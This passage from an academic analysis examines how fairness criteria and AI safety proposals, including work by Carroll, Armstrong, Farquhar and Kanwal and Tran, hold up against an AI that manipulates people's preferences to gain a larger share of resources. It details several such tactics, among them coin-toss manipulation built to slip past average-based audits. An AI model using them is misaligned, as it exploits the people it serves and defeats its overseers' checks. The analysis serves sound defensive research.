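Under undominated diversity, Ines's claim also ends if Tomas, whose weight has always been 0.1, would rather have her bundle than the AI's, so the AI doesn't need to change her preferences. Every envy-free division satisfies undominated diversity, but many divisions that satisfy it leave people envious, so an AI that can defeat the envy test can also defeat this weaker condition. Letting one person's preference end another's claim also creates a problem in compensating for disability. If one deaf man is content with his endowment, a deaf woman with the same endowment who badly misses music gets no compensation.

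Economists have defined a series of conditions between the envy test and undominated diversity. For a given group size $m$, every group $G$ of that size that includes $i$ must contain some $k$ with $E_i \succeq_k E_j$. This condition is the envy test when $m$ is 1, because the only group is then $i$ alone, and undominated diversity when $m$ is the whole population. Every group used to assess Ines's endowment includes Ines herself, so once she no longer envies the AI, her endowment satisfies all the conditions in the series.

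To protect Ines, a rule would have to leave out her own ranking or let a majority outvote it. Under a majority rule, she would keep her claim as long as most people preferred the AI's bundle. But most people can hear and would prefer to go on hearing, so the same rule would count the deaf man as disadvantaged even if he disagreed.

### What a share is worth to others

Undominated diversity is only one part of Van Parijs's theory. Birnbaum (2004), in *Real-Libertarianism, Structural Injustice and the Democratic Ideal*, explains that once undominated diversity is achieved, Van Parijs would then divide the value of external resources as equally as possible without shrinking the total so much that the people with the least end up with less. Like Dworkin, Van Parijs measures the value of a resource by its opportunity cost to other people.

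This part of the theory gives a single manipulated person some protection. Even if Ines has no interest in the AI's computing power, it remains valuable if many other people want it, and that value counts as part of the AI's share.

An equal-income market with more people shows the size of the effect. Suppose 99 people and the AI each have 100 tokens to buy shares of 5,000 units of computing power and 5,000 hectares of land. The AI's weight on computing power is still 0.9, and each person's starts at 0.5.

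| Whose weight the AI lowers to 0.1 | Price of computing power / land | Ines's bundle | AI's bundle | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.008 / 0.992 | (49.6, 50.4) | (89.3, 10.1) | 71.8 |
| Ines's only | 1.000 / 1.000 | (10, 90) | (90, 10) | 72.2 |
| All 99 people's | 0.216 / 1.784 | (46.3, 50.4) | (416.7, 5.6) | 270.8 |

When Ines and the AI were alone in the market, lowering her weight to 0.1 gave the AI 29 per cent more of each good. Here it gives the AI less than 1 per cent more, because the other 98 people still want computing power and keep its price up. Ines can still afford almost exactly the bundle she would have had without the AI's influence. By her earlier preferences she has lost a lot, since she values her new bundle, (10, 90), at 30 and the one she would have had at 50. But that loss comes from her choices rather than from worse prices, and if she recovers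 her old tastes before the next division, she can buy a bundle much like her old one.

### The solidarity approach

Olson (2020), in *The Importance of What We Care About*, rejects Parr's defence of the envy test because it takes an *individualist approach*, on which each individual's preferences are what matter. She proposes a *solidarity approach*, on which everyone's preferences matter, and argues that it can support something like the envy test even if the individualist approach can't.

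Olson's book on fair incomes works out such a criterion for combinations of a job and its pay. She separates *personal envy*, which depends on who is assigned which bundle, from *impersonal envy*, which doesn't. Someone who wants a better bundle at another person's expense must be able to give a reason that no free and equal person who regards everyone else as free and equal could reasonably reject. Olson argues that claims based on impersonal envy alone meet this standard. Under her *solidarity solution*, redistribution continues until everyone could choose their bundles simultaneously, so it is stricter than undominated diversity.

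The distinction seems to help against one of the AI's methods. If the AI has made Ines so attached to her own fields that she won't swap them, her refusal depends on the fields being hers. A criterion that ignores who was assigned which bundle would exclude that attachment, but it wouldn't exclude a change in how much she values land regardless of who owns it.

Olson repairs a thought experiment that Ronald Dworkin had considered and rejected as unworkable, and uses it to find fair combinations of work and pay. In it, everyone is equally talented and can choose any job, so pay reflects what people are willing to do, not how rare their abilities are. For example, a town of 100 people needs ten cleaners. Other jobs pay £2,000 a month, and nobody will clean for less than £2,400. If the AI employs the cleaners and gets one of them, Ines, to love cleaning, she would do it for £1,800. The other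 nine still want £2,400, so if all cleaners get the same pay, she gets £2,400 too. The common rate protects her, because an employer who could bargain with her alone would pay her £1,800.

This example extends Olson's argument, and her theory may not protect every manipulated person so well. Her standard of justification applies to someone who claims a better bundle, but Ines is content and claims nothing, so someone else would have to make the claim for her.

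### When a whole population has changed

The common rate stops protecting Ines once enough other people feel as she does. If the AI gets ten people in the town to love cleaning, it can fill every position at £1,800. It doesn't have to change the preferences of all 100, because pay depends only on the people who would take the job.

In the market for land and computing power, the AI gains most by changing everybody's preferences. When all 99 people have a weight of 0.1, the AI gets 416.7 units of computing power, and its bundle is worth almost four times as much to it as before. Each person loses only 3.3 units and has almost the same amount of land. This loss is worth about 3 per cent of their uninfluenced bundle by their earlier preferences, and less than 1 per cent by their current ones. Each of them might reasonably think the loss too small to investigate. All the bundles still cost 100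 tokens, so they are equal when measured by market value.

Van Parijs's treatment of jobs has the same weakness. Birnbaum explains that Van Parijs regards well-paid jobs as scarce resources and would tax the part of the wage that exceeds what the job would pay if everyone could bid for it. Persistent envy of other people's jobs indicates that there is something to tax. An AI that held a valuable position and convinced everyone else that it wasn't worth having would face no rival bids, so it would pay no tax.

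Societies have influenced whole groups of people without any AI. Birnbaum is concerned with gender norms. Women are still generally expected to take the main responsibility for housework and care, which hurts their careers and earnings. He doubts that a theory based on respecting people's actual preferences can object to the choices and patterns that sustain such inequalities, and argues that Van Parijs's theory needs to include a demand for substantive political equality. Applied to an AI, this demand would mean asking who had a say in forming the preferences that everybody now shares, as well as what each person received.

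Measures that don't use anyone's current preferences are less vulnerable to changes in those preferences. One such measure checks whether one party has more of every good than another, though here the AI passes it by holding very little land. A wealth index with weights fixed in advance would show the AI's gain. At the prices that would have prevailed without the AI's influence, its bundle is worth about 426 tokens and each person's is worth about 97.

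But in a democracy, citizens have to adopt such an index and keep supporting it. Nussbaum hopes that people with different views of life will come to agree on her list of capabilities, and an index of wealth would need similar support. People who no longer saw much use for computing power might vote to give it less weight, acting on a preference that the AI had given them.

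## Division rules that limit the gain from changing preferences

An AI that can change what people want can also change which rules of division they vote for, so it would be better for a society to choose its rules before the AI starts advising anyone. Five rules could limit what the AI gains by changing Ines's preferences. They were devised for this example, though some resemble published ideas.

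1. *Earlier-preferences test*: Ines must not envy the AI by the ranking she had before it influenced her.
2. *Double test*: Ines must not envy the AI by either her earlier or her current ranking.
3. *No-loss rule*: By her earlier ranking, Ines must do at least as well as in the uninfluenced division.
4. *Minimum share*: Ines must get at least an amount that the parties fixed in advance.
5. *Separate adviser*: Whoever advises Ines must not gain when she wants less.

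### Results in the market

In the equal-income market for computing power and land, Ines and the AI each have 100 tokens. Ines's original weight on computing power is 0.5, and the AI lowers it before the market opens. The minimum share in the table is 25 units of computing power.

| Ines's weight | Her bundle | Her value for her own / the AI's bundle, by her earlier ranking | Earlier-preferences test | No-loss rule | Minimum share |
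|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (35.7, 83.3) | 54.6 / 32.7 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.4 | (30.8, 85.7) | 51.4 / 31.4 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.3 | (25, 87.5) | 46.8 / 30.6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.1 | (10, 90) | 30.0 / 30.0 | Pass (tie) | Fail | Fail |
| 0.05 | (5.3, 90.5) | 21.8 / 30.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The double test gives the same results here as the earlier-preferences test, because Ines is never envious by her current ranking in an equal-income market. The table omits the separate-adviser rule because that rule restricts who may influence Ines, not which bundle she may receive.

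### Testing for envy by earlier preferences

The earlier-preferences test raises no alarm until Ines's weight falls below 0.1. With her original weight of 0.5, she envies the AI when the product of her two amounts is smaller than the product of the AI's:

$$CL < (100-C)(100-L) \iff C + L < 100.$$

So she envies the AI only if her units and hectares add up to less than 100. At a weight of 0.1 she has 10 units and 90 hectares, which add up to exactly 100. The AI can therefore raise the value of its own bundle from 56.2 to 72.2 without failing the test. If it could remove her interest in computing power completely, and no rule stopped it, its bundle would be worth 78.7, so the test still leaves it about 70 per cent of the possible gain.

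The test permits so much because (10, 90) was already envy-free by Ines's earlier ranking. The AI prefers it to every other division that passes. The market had given her more than that minimum, and the test doesn't protect the difference. The test works better when the AI picks the bundles. If the AI offers her 10 units and 60 hectares, the total is only 70, short of the 100 in (10, 90), and the division fails however much the AI has changed her preferences.

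The double test matters when Ines's earlier ranking is out of date. Suppose she has freely come to care mostly about land, with a weight of only 0.1 on computing power, and an official gives her 60 units of computing power and 40 hectares. By her earlier ranking, her bundle and the AI's are equally good, so the division passes the earlier-preferences test. By her current ranking, her bundle is worth 41.7 and the AI's 57.6, so the division fails the double test. At least one division of land and computing power always passes the double test, because equal shares pass by any ranking.

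Both tests require a record of Ines's ranking from before the AI influenced her. A statistical office with no stake in the division could collect these rankings, but it would have to interview people before the AI reached them. Both tests can also stop a division when nobody has done anything wrong. If Ines's weight fell to 0.05 because she came to love farming, the market would still fail both tests.

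### Comparing with the uninfluenced division

Even a fall to 0.4 would break the no-loss rule, because Ines would then value her bundle at 51.4 instead of 54.6. The rule also removes the AI's motive to change her preferences. The uninfluenced division is efficient by Ines's earlier ranking and the AI's own, so any division that keeps Ines at 54.6 or above leaves the AI at 56.2 or below.

Anyone who knows the rankings, budgets and quantities can rerun the market and check the arithmetic. But nobody can observe what Ines would want now if the AI had left her alone. The simplest substitute is her earlier ranking, but a rule that uses it can also block exchanges she wants because she freely changed her mind. Suppose she freely comes to prefer farming, and her weight falls to 0.1. Starting from the uninfluenced division, she would like to give the AI five units of computing power for three hectares.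 Both would gain by their current rankings, Ines from 76.6 to 77.9 and the AI from 56.2 to 58.9. But Ines would drop from 54.6 to 51.5 by her earlier ranking, so the rule forbids the exchange.

Errors in the record matter more for this rule than for the envy tests. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. If one interviewer's questions suggest a weight of 0.5 and another's suggest 0.4, the rule may show a loss even though Ines hasn't changed.

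Overseers could treat a loss as grounds for an investigation instead of a veto. They would then need records of what the AI told Ines and what it did to her supply of computing power. They should also check whether Tomas has lost, since he can lose too when Ines's weight falls.

### Fixing a minimum in advance

A minimum share requires no record of anyone's preferences. Ines could check a meter and a land registry to see whether she had received it. The parties still have to decide which goods the minimum covers and how high to set it. With a minimum of 25 units, the AI can lower her weight to 0.3 and raise the value of its own bundle to 62.7, a gain of 12 per cent. A minimum of 35.7 units would prevent even this gain, but it would force people to take more computing power than they had ever wanted.

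The AI may also wait until the market has closed before changing someone's preferences. Suppose Ines has 25 units of computing power and 87.5 hectares of land, and puts a weight of 0.3 on computing power. She would want about 1.5 hectares in return for one unit. If the AI then lowers her weight to 0.1, she will accept about 0.4 hectares. The AI can then buy up her minimum share for much less land unless the rule forbids her to sell it, and a ban would also bind people who had good reasons to sell.

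A fixed minimum can also become outdated. If the supply of computing power grows from 100 units to 1,000, a guarantee of 25 units shrinks from a quarter of the total to a fortieth. Setting the minimum as a fraction of the total avoids this.

### Separating advice from gain

The separate-adviser rule addresses the motive for influence but doesn't restrict the bundles. If an adviser with no stake in the computing power convinces Ines that farming suits her better, she may end up with 10 units and 90 hectares. The separate-adviser rule allows that division, although the no-loss rule would reject it.

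To enforce the rule, auditors would have to find out who owns the adviser, who pays for it, and what its developers trained it to do. Much of this appears in contracts and company accounts, so they wouldn't need to measure anyone's preferences. But two separately owned systems may have learned the same habits from the same training data, or may exchange favours that aren't in any contract. The AI that wants the computing power could also influence Ines without advising her, for instance by advertising to her or cutting off her supply.

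The adviser may also have its own interests. If its developers train it on Ines's ratings, it benefits from making her easy to please, even if it receives no computing power.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues analysed this last problem in 2024 with a model in which an AI serves one person whose preferences can change. They started from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function normally stays the same.

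In their version, a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, the person also has a cognitive state $\theta$. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s_t$ and the person's cognitive state:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same step can get several scores. In Ines's case, $s_t$ would be who holds what, $\theta_t$ would include her weight on computing power, and $a_t$ would be whatever the AI says or does to her.

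The best behaviour for the AI may depend on which score is used. For example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He originally wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants it always to show them. No behaviour is best by both his original and his later reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

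The numbers alone aren't enough to decide which Bob to follow. The same numbers would fit a boy who hates music lessons but would come to love them, and many people would want him to have the lessons. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

They measure influence against a policy of inaction, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if her cognitive states have a different probability of unfolding in some way than they would under inaction:

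$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

If Ines would have spent her summer on the farm even if the AI had done nothing, what she learned there doesn't count as the AI's influence. An objective gives the AI an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. This definition covers both good and bad influence, and applying it requires knowing what counts as inaction. That is unclear for an assistant she has consulted every day for years, because its sudden silence would also affect her.

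Making the AI short-sighted can remove its incentive to influence a person's preferences, but it also makes the AI ignore the long-term costs of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases with two reward functions, an AI that looks far enough ahead will influence the person if her average reward afterwards would be higher than any she could have had otherwise. A short-sighted AI would miss that opportunity. In their clickbait example, however, sensational posts please a user at once and then erode her trust, so only an AI that looks ahead avoids them.

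### Eight notions of alignment

An AI's designers have to choose which of a person's reward functions to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing and found that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

| Notion | What scores each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Influence pays if it makes later steps score higher |
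| Final reward | The preferences she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The preferences she starts with | The AI may hold her to them, or even drive her away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had at that step under inaction | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still drive her away from them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often only inaction is left |
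| Myopic reward | Her preferences at that step, with no thought for later ones | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may still drive her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences she could come to have | Often only inaction is left |

Final reward resembles how language models are usually trained on human ratings, because raters judge a reply after reading it. An AI can then score well by persuading them, whatever they thought before.

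Initial reward resembles the earlier-preferences test. The AI gains nothing from new preferences, because they don't count. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one and lead him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot that learned what its user Charlie wanted at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

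Maximising initial reward can even lead an AI to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, even though the life makes him hate being a poet.

ParetoUD, one of the notions Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, builds on *unambiguous desirability*. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can be expected to bring, as scored by $R_\theta$. The policy must do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

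$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that no other improves on by some reward functions without being worse by others.

In the market, the condition rules out lowering Ines's weight to 0.1, because she would then be worse off than in the uninfluenced division by both her old and new rankings. It also rules out raising her weight to 0.9, because she would be worse off by her old ranking, though better off by her new one. The condition also covers every other ranking she could come to have. A more persuasive AI could lead her to more of these rankings, which makes it harder to find an outcome that is acceptable under all of them.

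Carroll and colleagues worked through small invented examples and did not test the eight notions on people. They also assumed that the AI knows how the person's preferences work. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even full knowledge doesn't settle which preferences to follow. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

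Their model would need an addition to cover a division, because all its reward functions belong to the person the AI serves. The AI that shares land with Ines also wants something for itself. Even if we knew exactly which of her preferences count, we still wouldn't know how much the AI should get.

### Learning that an agent cannot rig

An allocator rarely knows Ines's ranking and has to learn it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

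The main example from Armstrong and colleagues is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can secure the 10 by asking her mother. She then chooses her career by choosing whom to ask, so she learns nothing from her mother's answer. They call this process *riggable*.

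They define two safeguards. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, which aim it will learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the aim and the agent only discovers them. For example, if the parents are sure to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still influence some unriggable processes to get an easier goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. Either way, it has a one-half chance of aiming for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

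The same trick works on Ines. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to lower her weight on computing power to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Her weight still averages 0.5. The AI's bundle is worth 72.2 to it if her weight falls and 50 if it rises, for an average of 61.1, compared with 56.2 if the AI leaves her weight unchanged. Overseers would miss this if they checked only whether the AI had shifted people's average tastes.

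Riggable processes can cause losses as well as unfairness. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every aim it is considering, just to end up with an easier one. They propose a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and compare it with the alternatives in simulations of an agent moving around a simple grid.

An allocator could satisfy the stricter condition if its task were to discover Ines's ranking on a particular past date. It could then gain nothing by influencing her after that date. But it would be applying her earlier preferences, with the same risk of ignoring what she has learned since.

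### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Designers can change what an AI gets credit for instead of limiting what it learns about people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. People's political beliefs may be an example. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give an AI no incentive to change people's preferences than have it encourage the "right" ones.

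They draw a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. An AI's action can affect its reward along several paths, and one of them may run through a person's preferences. The AI has an incentive to control those preferences only if such a path exists. Farquhar and colleagues therefore train the AI on the reward it would get if its action $a$ had all its other effects but left the delicate state $Z$ as it would have been under a default action $\bar a$:

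$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that the AI expects to follow afterwards.

Suppose the default is that the AI says nothing to Ines about computing power. It considers a month of conversations that would lower her weight to 0.1 and raise the value of its bundle to 72.2. The training objective calculates the AI's bundle as if her weight were still 0.5, so the conversations score 56.2, the same as silence, and the AI has no reason to hold them for the sake of a larger share.

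The AI might still change Ines by accident. Talking to her about farming because she asked may lower her weight just as much. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects and say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be stable because most people think critically and hear from many sides. This is less reassuring for someone who gets most of her ideas from one AI.

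*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's incentive to control something, which depends on whether it would benefit from doing so, from its intentions, which are its reasons for acting as it did. The paper proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Training an AI on an objective without a path through Ines's preferences should therefore prevent engineered contentment, which is deliberate by definition, but the AI could still make her content unintentionally.

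Designers would have to include everything relevant in the delicate state. If they listed Ines's weight on computing power but left out her attachment to her own fields, the AI would still have a reason to strengthen that attachment. They would also need a good causal model of her, because experiments can't identify these effects when they extend over more than one step. And since the safeguard is part of the training, outsiders would need access to the developer's records to confirm that it was used.

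Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation system built by other researchers, to show the method's dangers as well as its advantages. Carroll and colleagues regard the method as similar to natural shifts reward, so Derek's case is a problem for it too. An AI that gets no credit for changing Derek's ambition may still push him into a life that changes it.

### A budget for influence

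Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want and try to govern how. They object that following ParetoUD would often mean doing nothing, since inaction always satisfies it. They would instead have an AI promote people's well-being within five constraints, all of which bear on Ines's case.

The constraint closest to the no-loss rule is *bounded influence*. It compares the preferences a person can be expected to have under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those she would have under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

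$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two, $B$ is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit for each moment. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor when the AI's job is to teach.

Suppose $\theta$ is Ines's weight on computing power, with a baseline of 0.5 and a maximum allowed change $\delta_{\max}$ of 0.1. The AI may then lower her weight to 0.4. By her earlier ranking, she loses the equivalent of 6 per cent of the bundle she would have received without the AI's influence, and the AI gains 5 per cent. The limit therefore caps the AI's gain, and nobody has to judge whether a small change was legitimate.

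The budget is less useful for a one-time division because it adds up the distance over time. Holding Ines's weight at 0.4 for ten months uses ten times as much as holding it there for one, so an AI could use little of its budget by influencing her just before the market opens and letting her recover afterwards. The formula also compares averages, so it measures no influence if the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to move her weight to 0.1 or 0.9.

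The *epistemic integrity* constraint requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. It rules out telling Ines that her simulations need only 10 units. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between her immediate wants, her goals and her deeper commitments. An AI could satisfy this constraint by changing all of them together. *Reflective endorsement* requires that she approve of what happened, as judged by the preferences she has at the end. Engineered contentment passes easily, because the AI has made her content.

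*Empowerment under uncertainty* gives Ines more protection. The less sure the AI is of what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open. If there is a fair chance that Ines will want to run simulations again, the AI should not leave her with 10 units and no way to get more.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is conceptual, and they report no tests of it. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use, and how large the budget should be. They also admit that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since a limit on influence would then help preserve those preferences. The programme in Andhra Pradesh, which taught malnourished women to want clean water, might have exceeded any strict budget.

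Ines could help set the limits. Franklin and colleagues distinguish what people want from how they want their preferences to be formed. Someone may welcome new tastes that come from travel or argument but reject the same tastes if they come from hidden techniques. If Ines recorded such wishes before the AI advised her, overseers could let her trade away computing power if a summer on the farm had changed her mind, but object if a month of one-sided conversations had. They would need to know which of the two was responsible.

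### Standards that people negotiate

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A good assistant, for example, lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects the interests of people it doesn't serve.

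On this view, an adviser and an allocator would have different duties, which supports keeping the roles separate. An adviser could discuss farming with Ines freely, while an allocator might have to keep silent about anything that affected its own share. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar division of labour, in which judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train language models on people's judgements of whether replies are helpful, harmless and truthful, so they could add a standard against manipulation in the same way. But the results may be fragile, because when researchers trained a model on simulated users' ratings, mixing in safety examples hardly reduced its manipulation.

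Negotiated standards also depend on what the negotiators want. If the AI has already persuaded them that computing power is worth little, they may agree to a low minimum share and see no need for a separate adviser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer two accounts of a fair agreement. The first requires that everybody benefit compared with a fair starting position. The second requires that the parties be able to justify the standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Under the second, Ines could object to a standard because of how the AI obtained other people's consent, though someone would first have to discover what it did.

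Sometimes the parties won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this does little harm if each can run a separate AI without much effect on the others. Ines and the AI can't do this, because every unit of computing power the AI keeps is one that she doesn't have. They would need a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as 50 units and 50 hectares each. By her original ranking, Ines would value her half at 50, compared with 54.6 for her share in the uninfluenced market. The AI would value its half at 50, compared with 56.2. Both would therefore have a reason to agree on a market whose rules kept the AI from changing Ines's preferences first.
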